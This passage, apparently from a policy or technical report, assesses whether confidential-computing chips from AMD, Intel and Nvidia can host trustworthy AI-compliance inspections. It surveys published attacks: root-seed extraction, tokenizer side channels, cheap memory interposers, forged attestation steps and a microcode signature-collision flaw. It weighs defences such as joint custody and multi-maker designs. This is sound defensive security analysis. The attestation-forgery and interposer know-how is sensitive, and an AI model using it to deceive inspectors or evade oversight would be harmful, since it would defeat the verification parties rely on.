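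Five attacks in about 13 months undermined the Secure Processor's control of protected memory, and members of one university group took part in all five. A state could assign far more people to the same work. The group may have succeeded partly because researchers had only recently begun to examine this part of the chip, though. A redesign might prevent the whole class of attacks, and large customers have a reason to press for one. Google, which rents out these machines, had researchers on the Skyfall team. But it would be unwise to assume that chips already in data centres will need no further patches.

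### Why the Milan key seed matters more than an ordinary bug

A version check protects the inspecting party only if the operator cannot forge a newer version number. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) showed that an operator can forge one with software alone on AMD's Milan chips, the first generation with SEV-SNP.

Each Milan chip has a secret root seed stored in its fuses, tiny links that permanently record data. When the chip starts, it hashes the seed repeatedly and gives the firmware only the value for its own version. Simplified to one layer of firmware, with version numbers up to 255, the rule is:

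seed(255) = root seed

seed(v − 1) = Hash(seed(v))

Version 3 of the firmware receives seed(3). It can calculate seed(2) from that, but not seed(4), because nobody can run the hash backwards. The chip's signing key depends on the seed that the firmware receives. Someone who breaks version 3 can therefore sign reports as version 3 or an older one, but a party that insists on version 4 will reject them.

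AMD relied on this rule after it disclosed in 2021 that Milan chips had a flaw in how they decrypt their firmware. The faulty code is in permanent memory, so AMD could not repair it, and an operator can always reinstall the vulnerable firmware. AMD raised the version number of the fixed firmware so that the vulnerable firmware could sign only as an old version.

Shen and Qin used the 2021 flaw to run their own code on the Secure Processor. They found that AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses that hold the root seed but not from writing to them, and that write access was enough to work out the seed. Earlier researchers had obtained the seed only with physical access to the chip. An operator with the seed can produce a valid signature for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not yet released.

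Installing the latest firmware does not solve the problem, because the operator can extract the seed before updating, and the update does not change the seed. The inspecting party would receive a report with the right measurement, a fresh nonce and the newest version number, and could not tell whether the chip or the operator had signed it. The operator could produce this report without running the inspector. A party can usually deal with a bug by demanding a patched machine, but a Milan machine can no longer prove that it is patched.

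On 29 April 2026, AMD told the researchers that an internal expert saw no need for action because the attack first requires a vulnerability that was already public. This does not address the main concern, which is that extracting the root seed defeats AMD's 2021 remedy. That remedy left the old flaw in place and relied on the seed to limit the damage.

For now, the safest response is to refuse Milan chips for inspections. Shen and Qin found that Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips run an additional check on decrypted firmware, which blocks the first part of the attack. They demonstrated the extraction only on Milan, so it is uncertain whether later chips would protect their seeds if someone found another way to run code on the Secure Processor.

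Encrypted records that a developer stores for a future inspection may also be at risk, because Rinberg's monitoring design seals their decryption key to one chip. If the sealing depended on a Milan chip's root seed, someone who extracted the seed could probably recreate the sealing key and read months of stored logs. Using a new key for each inspection would limit the damage.

### The shorter record of attacks on Intel TDX

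Researchers have published fewer attacks on Intel's TDX. SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks* describes Heckler, a 2024 attack on both TDX and SEV-SNP in which a malicious hypervisor sends interrupts that change what a protected program does. *TDXdown*, also from 2024, reports ways for a hypervisor to advance a TDX machine one instruction at a time and count its instructions.

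Intel's list of known flaws is shorter than AMD's partly because of design. Staleus does not apply to TDX, because Intel does not use a separate security processor like AMD's as its root of trust. But the list is also shorter partly because outsiders can examine less of Intel's system. Schlüter and colleagues set out to test whether false routing could break either company's protection. They soon gave up on Intel because its checking mechanism was proprietary and undocumented, and turned to AMD, which had published documentation and some source code. Intel's shorter list is therefore weak evidence that TDX is safer.

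Outside reviews are better evidence. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) examined version 1.5 of the Intel software that manages protected machines. The reviewers built a tool for experimenting with the production version on real hardware, and wrote proof-of-concept exploits as they found bugs. They also searched the code with Google's AI model Gemini, which was easy because the code depends on only one outside library. Easier searches help chip makers find flaws before release, but they also help a state that wants to find flaws and keep them secret.

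AMD's firmware has had similar scrutiny. According to Shen and Qin, AMD and Google found several vulnerabilities in an audit before SEV-SNP's release, and an outside researcher found more after AMD published part of the firmware in 2023. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) used a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. It tested nearly a hundred properties of the commands that software uses to control SEV-SNP, and found several attacks. Its model did not cover the network beneath those commands, which Fabricked and Mior exploited, so even a thorough review can miss attacks on parts of the system it leaves out.

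### Side channels against an AI inspector

An operator may be able to learn what the inspector is reading without breaking into the protected machine. AI models are vulnerable to this because some parts of their software use different memory addresses for different inputs.

TDXRay, an attack on Intel TDX, exploits the tokenizer, which splits text into the short units a language model processes. The tokenizer looks up pieces of text in a table. *OTRO* (2026) explains that the hypervisor can see which 64-byte block of memory each lookup touches, although the contents stay encrypted. The attacker first submits known text to learn the locations of the table's entries, which stay in place until the program restarts. The attacker then uses the sequence of lookups in a victim's request to reconstruct the text, with more than 90% similarity across several model families.

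Reconstruction of that quality would defeat an inspection's first guarantee. An inspecting party that ran the server could read most of the training records, and a developer that ran it could read the secret tests. Limiting the inspection software to three verdicts would not help, because the text leaks while the software is processing it. A GPU would not necessarily help either, since the tokenizer normally runs on the main processor. The parties could turn their text into tokens before encrypting it, but they would then have to check that later steps do not reveal the tokens in the same way.

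Other attacks use encrypted memory itself as a signal. AMD's memory encryption can be written as:

ciphertext = Encrypt(key, address, plaintext)

The same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If the inspector keeps its running count of matches with the prohibited dataset at a fixed address, an operator whose hypervisor can read the ciphertext can't decrypt the count, but can see the ciphertext change whenever the inspector finds a match. An operator who also knows which file the inspector is reading can tell which files matched.

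*CipherSteal* (2025) used these patterns to reconstruct images and video that a protected neural network had received. *HyperTheft* (2024) used them to recover a network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. HyperTheft is less of a threat to an inspection if the inspection's model is public, but CipherSteal targets the kind of secret input that an inspector reads. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) showed that a hypervisor can learn more by moving encrypted pages in memory, and extracted keys and passwords.

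AMD's *SNPeek* (2026) points to ciphertext hiding as a defense against this group of attacks. This Zen 5 feature stops the hypervisor from seeing even the encrypted contents of memory. Asad and colleagues add that a virtual machine can require the feature, so both parties should insist on it. However, it does not hide which addresses a program uses, and Mior worked with the feature turned on.

Methods that make AI models faster can also create leaks. Some language-model servers skip calculations that a particular input does not need, and *SparSEEty* (2026) extracted tokens from such servers. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovered weights from a small neural network in an SGX enclave, because a standard mathematical function accessed different memory for different values. An inspection program should therefore avoid such shortcuts, even if that makes it slower.

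Chip makers leave most of this work to software developers, and AMD kept to that position in its May 2026 response to TDXRay. AMD takes the same position in *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* on attacks that use the processor's controls for sharing cache and memory. AMD's August 2026 bulletin on extracting secrets from virtual machines through power use lists server chips from its first to fifth generations.

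It is practical to write a short encryption routine that gives off no such signals, but much harder to do the same for a language model and the large amount of software around it. An inspector would need protection like Duddu and He's fixed reading order at every step where secret text affects memory access or timing. Side channels are a lasting weakness of this hardware because its makers do not promise to remove them. How much they reveal depends on the inspection program.

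### What evidence would settle the dispute

If well-funded researchers with full documentation spent two or three years without finding a new way to read protected memory or forge a report on a current, fully patched chip, that would be stronger evidence that software breaks are temporary bugs. Quick patches alone would not show this. Intel would have to let the researchers examine how it checks the processor's internal routing. AMD would have to let them test the permanent start-up code and the fuses. It would also have to show that the root seed stays secret even after an attacker runs code on the Secure Processor.

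The parties would also need to test the inspection software itself. Independent experts with full control of the hypervisor could run it on invented training records, then report how much of the text and how many of the matches they recovered. The makers' reviews cannot show this, because the amount recovered depends on the model, the tokenizer and the rest of the inspection software.

Further breaks of the same kind on chips with a redesigned start-up process would favour the opposite view. The parties should then assume that whoever controls the hypervisor can read the records and forge the verdict, so neither side should control it alone.

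## Can an operator who can touch the server break in?

Patches can fix flaws in firmware but cannot change the circuits that encrypt a server's memory. Chip makers also do not promise protection against physical attacks, even though the technician who services the server may work for the developer under inspection. If such a technician can break in cheaply, the inspecting party cannot accept a verdict from a machine on the developer's premises, even if its firmware is up to date.

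Buyers can easily miss the exclusion. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a news article, reports that none of the three chip makers displays it prominently. All three also promote TEEs for servers in remote locations, where physical access is one of the main threats. According to the article, more than a dozen other organisations made confusing, misleading or false public assurances about their TEEs.

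### What chip makers gave up to protect large memories

Intel's first SGX chips had two defences that its current servers lack. The same data looked different in memory each time the processor wrote it, and the processor could detect when someone had put old data back. Both defences can be built on a counter for each small block of memory, which goes up by one at every write:

ciphertext = Encrypt(key, address, counter, data)

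tag = Authenticate(key, address, counter, ciphertext)

Suppose the inspector writes "no match" to the same address for several files in a row. The counter changes with each write, so someone recording the memory traffic sees unrelated ciphertexts. If that person puts back an earlier ciphertext and its tag, the tag fails the processor's check against the current counter.

The counters need protection too, or an attacker could restore an old counter along with the old data. There are too many to keep inside the processor, so SGX arranged them in a tree. Counters in memory protected the data, a second level protected those counters, and so on up to a small top level inside the processor. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025) explains why Intel removed the tree when it extended SGX to servers with several processors. Each extra level multiplied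 the protected memory by eight but required more memory reads to check each block, and programs that used a lot of protected memory already ran noticeably slower.

The change raised the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, according to Chuang, Seto and colleagues, who developed the TEE.fail attack. That is a factor of 2,048, so the old design would have needed four more levels. The tree also takes up space. If one entry protects eight others of the same size, the total is

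1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + … = 1/7

of the protected memory, or about 146 gigabytes for a terabyte, before counting the tags on the data.

Intel's replacement uses only the key and the address, as AMD's encryption does. Johnson and colleagues describe the consequences in a paper Intel first published in 2021. Protection against software attacks stays the same because other checks inside the processor replace the tree. Against hardware attacks, the new design no longer protects integrity or prevents replay, and it keeps data secret only from someone who sees the ciphertext once.

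Someone who watches for longer can build a dictionary of which ciphertext stands for which value. The processor encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, and each block has its own dictionary (Intel, 2026). The dictionary for a block that can hold only "match" or "no match" has two entries.

Without freshness, meaning proof that memory holds the latest value written, the processor accepts old data because it still decrypts correctly. If an operator could keep the inspector's count of matches at zero in memory, the genuine program might calculate "compliant" from a false count.

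### Four cheap devices in a year

An academic team attacked enclaves through the memory bus in 2020, but the usual estimate for the equipment was about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues later showed that hobbyists could do it with second-hand parts for less than $1,000. Another method, BadRAM, used memory modules altered to misreport their size. ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* reports that BadRAM could fake SEV-SNP attestation reports with less than $10 of equipment.

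The table compares the four memory interposers that researchers disclosed between September 2025 and September 2026. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory, and most new servers use DDR5.

| Attack | Access needed | Cost of parts | Systems affected | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, autumn 2025 | Physical access to the memory | About $1,000 | Intel SGX on 3rd-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 | An attestation key, and with it forged reports |
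| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Physical access and privileged software | Under $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Reading and changing SGX memory, forged attestation on SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical access and control of the operating system kernel | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Secret keys, forged Intel reports, false assurance about Nvidia GPUs |
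| DDRop, September 2026 | One brief visit, plus control of the hypervisor and BIOS | $159 | Intel TDX and SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Altered memory, and on TDX also readable secrets and forged attestation |

Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, gives the costs of the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks and traces both attacks to memory encryption that lacks integrity and freshness protection. Particle News reports that WireTap took about 45 minutes to extract an attestation key. Intel and AMD servers check at start-up for two addresses that lead to the same memory, but The Hacker News (2025) reports that the Battering RAM device could evade this check by creating the duplicate address while the machine was running.

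TEE.fail extended the threat to current servers. The attack extracted the key that certifies a machine's attestation keys, and it worked on an Intel server that Intel's own system rated fully up to date. Anyone with that key could sign any SGX or TDX report without running anything in a TEE. A developer could use it to pass off an ordinary computer as the genuine inspector and receive the key to the secret tests.

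SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that the same forged report undermined Nvidia's protection, which relies on the confidential virtual machine. Chuang and colleagues passed off a GPU attestation from another computer as their own and ran AI work with no TEE protection. They did not have to probe the GPU.

Better protection of attestation keys would not stop all of these attacks. The team also read a secret key directly from a blockchain application's enclave, without using the stolen attestation key. On an AMD Zen 5 server, they extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine that ran carefully written encryption software. AMD's ciphertext hiding was on, but it only stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, and the interposer reads that memory from the wires outside the processor.

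These first attacks on DDR5 used bulky equipment and had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small board that works at the memory's full speed and drops chosen writes, so the processor later reads old contents as if they were new. The parts for one device cost $159 when ordering enough for ten, excluding research and assembly. Once someone has installed the board, the operator can carry out the rest of the attack in software.

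On Intel TDX, the team demonstrated two ways to defeat an inspection. In the first, they switched another party's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and then restored the original settings. Each attempt had about a 50% chance of success. The machine's attestation status did not change, so neither party would have seen anything wrong.

The second was a forgery, in which the team launched its own virtual machine and replaced the machine's measurement with that of a trusted program. The server then signed the false measurement with its real key. Because no key was stolen, checking a list of revoked keys would not expose the fraud.

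TDX has an optional cryptographic integrity mode that stores a short tag with each block of memory. The debug attack works only in the default mode, but the forgery works in both. The tag covers the encrypted data and its address but includes no counter, so an old block with its old tag still passes the check. The parties should insist on cryptographic integrity, though it would not make the measurement trustworthy on a server that one side could tamper with.

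DDRop also interferes with protected memory on AMD's SEV-SNP, but the team describes forging attestation only on TDX. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system and that earlier attacks had only read data.

The Hacker News (2025) reported in October 2025 that there was no evidence anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. This is somewhat reassuring for cloud customers, but less so for an inspecting party, because an operator who broke in would hide it.

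### What Intel, AMD and Nvidia answered

Intel, which kept such attacks out of scope after TEE.fail, listed its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors among the affected platforms. It correctly described WireTap and Battering RAM as specific to third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4, but this offered little reassurance once TEE.fail and DDRop had extended the attacks to DDR5. Intel has told the TEE.fail team that new microcode cannot fix the memory encryption in existing chips.

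Intel's April 2026 technical paper rates secrecy under physical attack as "partial" and replay protection as "no" in both TDX modes. DDRop therefore exploited a gap that Intel had documented five months earlier.

AMD takes the same position on Battering RAM. Its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says that the company plans no fix because the attack is outside the published threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that required physical access, in which an intruder could run code on the Secure Processor. AMD also called this attack out of scope, but it still issued fixes in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence. The difference seems to be practical, since AMD could fix this flaw in firmware.

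Nvidia publicly excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what it protects against, but that phrase doesn't really describe attacks with a device built from second-hand parts. Nvidia can't block such devices on its own, though, because they target Intel's and AMD's memory protection.

### Guards in a commercial cloud

Supporters of today's hardware can answer that cloud companies already lock their server rooms, watch them with cameras and keep customers out. If a domestic regulator and the developer it inspects both rent the server from a cloud company with no stake in the result, the developer cannot visit the machine. It would have to bribe or plant someone who can.

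One technician probably could not break in alone. TEE.fail requires control of the operating system kernel, and DDRop requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS. A cloud company can reserve that control for staff who never enter the server room. An attack would then need at least two dishonest employees, or a technician working with a hacker. Cameras would record someone opening the server, but a technician also has to open it to replace a faulty memory module, and could finish within minutes. The company would need to inspect every module before and after such work.

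Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects responded to TEE.fail by adopting lists of approved processors or location checks like the one Rezabek and colleagues designed. Neither measure detects an interposer inside an approved server, so both still depend on the guards.

Guards at the door also don't protect against a device that arrives with the equipment. De Meulemeester and colleagues warn that someone could plant an interposer or swap a memory module during delivery. They also mention that a government could compel access. KU Leuven (2025), where part of this research was done, says states could use Battering RAM for large-scale surveillance without leaving a trace.

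For a domestic regulator and an ordinary company, an unrelated cloud provider is probably good enough if it controls deliveries and repairs as well as entry. This changes when the provider is also the developer under inspection, as when Google's cloud hosted the 2026 pilot on Google's own model. In a hostile inspection with that arrangement, the guards, technicians and administrators would all work for the inspected party.

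### Guards at a site that a state runs

Guards at a state-run site can keep out thieves and foreign agents, but they will not stop technicians sent by the state. The state can also appoint the hypervisor's administrators, edit the camera footage and order the parts. Each device costs only $159, and the DDRop designs are public. An inspecting party should assume that a capable state can read the secret tests and forge the verdict on any current confidential server in its sole custody.

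Inspecting the server just before the session would not be enough. DDRop requires a device to be in place during the session, but an operator could install it in one brief visit after the inspectors leave. The operator could also extract an attestation key months before the inspection, remove the equipment and present a machine that looked untouched. A seal applied on the day of the inspection would be too late to prevent that theft.

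The parties would therefore need to control each server from its purchase until its destruction, and neither side should be able to predict the purchase. They might buy ten servers through ordinary dealers, choose two at random to use for inspections, and take the others apart to look for added components. If one party was ever alone with a server, the other should reject it, even if its attestation is valid.

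Under joint custody, guards are a strong defense against interposers, because staff from both sides would have to miss the same intrusion or collude in it.

### What a hardware repair would cost

Battering RAM says that a real defence would require a fundamental redesign of memory encryption. The processor would have to encrypt each write differently, detect changes to the stored data and reject old data. Intel's first SGX chips did all of this, but it is hard to do for a terabyte of memory at a price and speed that cloud customers will accept.

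Intel's cryptographic integrity mode stores its tags in space that the memory otherwise uses to correct errors. This avoids extra memory traffic, but the server can correct fewer errors and so becomes less reliable. Counters to check that a block is current would need more space, and the processor would have to read or cache them before it could accept the block.

How much this would slow an inspection depends on how much protected memory the program has and how often it uses that memory. Johnson and colleagues give no single percentage for the tree, but they say that removing it left only a small delay on each memory operation. A cloud company that sells computing by the hour would notice even a modest slowdown, but the parties to an inspection could accept a much larger one. If restored protection halved the server's speed, a 100-hour inspection would take 200 hours, and the extra wait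 would be worthwhile for a verdict that both sides can believe. The slowdown might also be smaller for an AI inspector that does most of its work in the GPU's own memory.

Software can supply only part of the missing protection. Intel suggests mixing random values into sensitive data, but warns that doing so only once just makes the attacker's dictionary larger. The program has to change the values at every write, which takes more storage. TEE.fail also recommends software countermeasures, though these would probably require substantial resources. Randomness hides values from someone recording the traffic, but it does not stop DDRop from discarding a write. The inspector's programmers also cannot change the Intel software that holds the attestation keys.

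An older SGX chip with the full tree would resist this kind of replay, so it could still host an inspection small enough to fit in an enclave. The parties would have to confirm that the chip had the fixes for Foreshadow and Plundervolt, and they would depend on an ageing product.

The closest recently announced products are tamper-resistant versions of AMD's Versal devices. AMD announced them in November 2026 to protect critical information from sophisticated physical attacks, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. They belong to the Versal AI Edge Series, which is not a line of server processors, so they would not replace the machine that runs a large inspector. But they show that AMD will build physical protection when customers ask for it. Intel's April 2026 paper still offers no replay protection against physical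 attacks on its servers, and an update could not add it to existing servers.

### Tests for new chips and for guarded sites

Published attacks already show that an operator left alone with a current server can break in. Tests are still useful for future chips that restore freshness and for guarded sites that use today's chips.

A chip maker that claimed to have restored freshness could submit its chip to the same kind of long, fully documented testing that would settle the dispute over software breaks. The independent teams would also need interposers that work at full memory speed and as much time alone with the server as a hostile operator would have. They would try to read a planted passage from invented training records, change a verdict from "violation" to "compliant", and obtain a valid attestation report for a doctored copy of the inspection software. The maker should let them publish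 any success. If they all failed, keeping the server in one party's building would become much more credible, but a single repeatable success would rule it out.

The parties could test a guarded site sooner. Each would appoint a team to try to place a harmless dummy board in a server without the joint guards noticing. The teams would try during a delivery, a memory replacement and an inspection. A real technician should help them, because a state could recruit one. If the teams succeeded even occasionally, the parties would need stricter custody before trusting the site with state secrets. If they failed repeatedly, current confidential processors could be good enough for the site despite their weak memory protection.

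## Can rivals rely on a chip maker's keys?

Both parties have to trust the company that made the processor, even if guards keep probes away from the server and patches repair its firmware. They accept an attestation report because the maker's certificate ties the signing key to a genuine chip. A government that could get false certificates from the maker could forge reports without attacking a server.

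### From the maker's root key to a single chip

AMD's chain has three keys, as Asad and colleagues explain. AMD keeps its root key in hardware security modules, devices that use a key without revealing it. It uses the root key only to certify one intermediate key for each processor family. The intermediate key certifies the signing key of every chip in that family, and the chip's key signs the attestation report. A party checks the chain in this order:

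Verify(root key, intermediate certificate)

Verify(intermediate key, chip certificate)

Verify(chip key, report)

AMD also writes the list of revoked certificates, so that list would not expose a false certificate that AMD had issued on purpose.

AMD also offers cloud companies an alternative signing key. Its certificate leaves out the chip's identifier, which the ordinary certificate contains and some of these companies prefer to hide. AMD keeps the secret seeds for these alternative keys, so someone inside AMD could presumably recreate them. The parties to an inspection should refuse the alternative keys for that reason, and because without the identifier they could not match a report to the machine they installed.

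Intel and Nvidia each run their own certificate chains, so an inspector that uses an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU depends on both companies' keys.

### A valid report for a program that never ran

Someone who controlled AMD's intermediate key for a current processor family could fake a whole inspection without owning an AMD chip:

1. The forger creates a key pair on an ordinary computer.
2. The forger signs a certificate stating that the new public key belongs to an AMD chip with the latest firmware.
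3. The forger writes a report containing the genuine inspector's measurement, the checking party's nonce and a public encryption key.
4. The forger signs the report with the new private key.

The forgery passes every check without any flaw in the cryptography or the chips. The developer and the inspecting party then send the keys to their secret data, encrypted for what they believe is the inspector. The forger uses those keys to read the training records and the secret tests, picks a verdict, and signs another report attributing the verdict to the genuine program.

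Gloria Z suggests adding defences that make fraudulent attestations easier to notice. One option is a public log of every chip certificate, like the logs browsers require for website certificates. Two different keys for the same chip and firmware version would then be a warning sign. A certificate for an invented chip would look like one for a real new chip, though, so the parties would also need a list of the chips they had installed.

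In a jointly guarded facility, the inspectors can record the chip's public key while both sides are standing in front of the machine. If they later accept only that key, a false certificate for another key is useless. The key changes with the firmware version, so they would have to record the new key in the same way after every update. Someone with a copy of the chip's built-in secret could still forge reports.

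### Makers that cheat and makers that obey

Users of SEV-SNP must trust AMD to protect its root keys, to write sound firmware, to supply authentic certificates and not to have built backdoors into the silicon. Asad and colleagues describe this as exchanging trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one.

A maker that cheated on its own initiative would risk its business, since discovery could drive away customers everywhere. That risk has not always deterred cheating. Journalists revealed in 2020 that American and West German intelligence agencies had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened encryption machines to governments for decades.

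A backdoor in a chip's circuits is normally present in every chip of a series, so many people have a chance to find it. A backdoor in microcode is easier to limit to one machine. The maker could put it into an update for the server that hosts an inspection and remove it with another update afterwards.

Compulsion is a separate worry, because a government could force even an honest chip maker to sign a false certificate. One would be enough, and few employees would have to know about it. Hardware security modules would not prevent this, because they are built to stop theft of the keys and the signature would be authorised.

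Governments have legal means of applying such pressure. In 2016, an American court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone by writing and signing special software. Apple fought the order publicly, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. Neither example shows that a government has forced a chip maker to falsify an attestation, but a secret order to do so might never become public. Gloria Z concludes that a treaty probably cannot rely only on makers based in one country.

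### The mistake in AMD's signature check

A maker can also undermine its own signatures by mistake. AMD processors are supposed to accept a microcode update only if AMD has signed it. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) reproduces an advisory in which Google's security team reported that it could defeat this check on Zen 1 to Zen 4 chips. The attacker needs administrator access to the server outside the virtual machine, which an inspection's operator already has.

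A digital signature normally covers a short hash of the update. This is safe only if nobody can construct a second update with the same hash. AMD calculated the hash with CMAC, a function meant for people who share a secret key and want to detect changes to their messages. In simplified form, CMAC works through a message one block at a time:

state(i) = Encrypt(key, state(i − 1) ⊕ block(i))

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings of bits and writing 1 wherever they differ. The last state, after a small adjustment, becomes the hash. Suppose an attacker replaces the earlier blocks with malicious code, which changes the state before block i to state′(i − 1). An attacker who has the key can calculate both states and insert this correction:

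block′(i) = block(i) ⊕ state(i − 1) ⊕ state′(i − 1)

The two changes cancel out, so the state after block i is the same as in the genuine update. If the remaining blocks are also the same, the final hash is too, and AMD's signature on the genuine update is valid for the malicious one.

Every chip needed the CMAC key to check updates, so extracting it from one chip exposed all the others that used it. In a follow-up message, Solar Designer quotes Google's finding that the key in an old Zen 1 chip was an example key from a publication by NIST, the US standards agency. AMD reused it until at least Zen 4. With that key, Google produced false public keys that had the same hash as AMD's real one.

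Google's test update made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. It also marked the number as invalid, so correctly written software would reject it. A hostile operator could leave out that warning. The inspector creates its key pair from random numbers, so an operator who could predict them might work out the private key and decrypt both sides' secrets.

Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024. AMD sent its customers a fix on 17 December, and the two companies disclosed the problem on 3 February 2025. Google held back the details and tools until 5 March to give users time to update. The fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function, and the AMD Secure Processor installs the new check before the main cores can load a tampered update.

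AMD rates the flaw as high severity and added Zen 5 to the affected products in April 2025. A confidential virtual machine's attestation report can confirm that the server has the fix. Ubuntu notes that a complete repair requires a BIOS update from the computer's manufacturer, so an inspecting party should check that each server has the update.

AMD's first Zen server chips went on sale in 2017, about seven years before Google's report. Nothing in Google's account suggests that AMD made the mistake deliberately. But a deliberate backdoor could look much the same, and a suspicious government might not believe that the flaw was accidental.

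### What China and the United States have alleged

Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, and Chinese authorities have publicly questioned whether their products are safe. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, an AI chip for the Chinese market, as Fortune (2025) reported. The regulator asked for an explanation and supporting documents.

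Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* gives, in English, the regulator's reasons for summoning Nvidia. American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips, and unnamed American experts had reportedly said that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. Both reasons concern what the United States might require or what Nvidia might be able to do, and neither is a finding that the H20 contains a backdoor.

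Nvidia replied that its products have no backdoors for remote access or control, according to Reuters' *Nvidia denies backdoor risks in H20 AI chip amid China's cybersecurity concerns* (2025). In heise online's *Nvidia's response to China*, the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., also rejects built-in kill switches because they would create single points of failure.

The accusations against Intel came in October 2024 from the Cybersecurity Association of China, which Reuters (2024) describes as an industry group with close ties to the Chinese state. Reuters also reported the association's call for a security review of Intel products. Some of its complaints concerned flaws that academic researchers had already documented. China Daily's *Chinese cyber association calls for review of Intel products* lists GhostRace, NativeBHI and Indirector among these.

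The association also accused Intel of providing a backdoor through its Management Engine, a separate controller that runs alongside the main processor. Geopolitechs reports that the association suspected Intel of collaborating with the US National Security Agency. These are allegations, and Intel has long said that it does not build backdoors into its products.

American officials also have suspicions. Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November 2026 amid allegations that Chinese intelligence had recruited someone close to him. *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the board's inquiry concluded no company secrets had been compromised, and that there was no legal finding of export violations against him. It also describes a Reuters review of Chinese projects worth about $3.2 billion that were tied to restricted Nvidia processors. Chinese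 organisations evidently still want these chips despite concern about backdoors, although running a commercial service on them is less risky than trusting them with state secrets.

The United States also controls where the chips go. *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports a rule, announced on 16 November, that requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. A neutral inspection site in one of those countries might therefore need US permission to import its hardware. Experts quoted in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, said such pressure could speed up China's move to domestic chips.

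The Chinese company Hygon already sells server chips with a TEE that encrypts virtual machines in much the same way as AMD's, with certificates that lead back to Hygon's own root key. An American inspecting party would have the same worry about that key as a Chinese developer has about AMD's.

### Open designs and keys tied to the silicon

OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for the part of a chip that holds its keys and checks its firmware. Gloria Z points out that some open security designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Openness helps most in catching mistakes. For example, an outside reviewer who could read AMD's update check would have had a good chance of noticing that it used CMAC as a hash.

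Even if a chip's design is open, the parties still can't tell from it whether the factory followed it. In theory, they could check by photographing a chip's top layer under a scanning microscope, removing that layer and repeating, but Harack and colleagues are unsure whether this is feasible for an advanced chip. Suppose the parties buy 100 processors and examine 10 at random this way, which destroys them. If the factory altered 50 of the 100, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is over 99.9%. If it altered only one, the chance is 10%, and one altered chip may be enough to compromise the inspection when a single server hosts it.

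The parties could instead oversee a chip's design and production together. Harack and colleagues expect leading manufacturers and their governments to resist this strongly because it could reveal trade secrets. Jointly producing a simpler, slower chip seems more plausible. Such a chip could hold keys and sign reports, but it could not encrypt the memory traffic of another maker's processor, so it would replace only part of that maker's role.

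A physically unclonable function addresses the possibility that the maker kept a copy of the chip's secret. It derives a key from tiny random differences between transistors, so the maker never has to choose the key or write it into fuses. For example, the chip can record whether each of many memory cells settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. Some cells vary from one start to the next, so the chip uses error correction to recover the same key each time.

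Gloria Z considers this a possible way to avoid trusting the maker for key provenance. Someone must still establish which public key belongs to which chip. If the maker does that alone, the parties must again trust its certificate authority, so they would have to record the key together when they install the machine. They would also have to believe that the circuit derives the key from its transistors and does not reveal it elsewhere, so the problem of checking the finished chip remains. Harack and colleagues say serious questions remain about the security of on-chip keys, including keys derived this way.

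### Two makers instead of one

The parties could run the inspection on chips from two makers and accept a verdict only if both agree. Suppose there is a 10% probability that a hostile party controls each maker's keys or chips, and that the two risks are independent. A forger then needs both makers:

P(forged verdict) = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

But each chip reads all the data, so control of either one exposes the secrets:

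P(exposed data) = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19

One hostile chip can also block the verdict by returning a different one. Adding a chip from a third maker and accepting any two matching verdicts would make blocking harder, but it would expose the secrets to another chip.

| Arrangement | Forged verdict | Exposed data | Hostile chip blocks the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two chips, both read everything and must agree | 1% | 19% | 19% |
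| Two chips, each holds half of the split data | 1% | 1% | 19% |
| Three chips, all read everything and two must agree | 2.8% | 27.1% | 2.8% |

Splitting the data between the two chips prevents either from reading any of it alone. For each bit r of the training records, the developer picks a random bit s. One chip receives s and the other receives r ⊕ s. Each set looks random, and only someone with both can recover the records. The inspecting party splits its secret tests in the same way.

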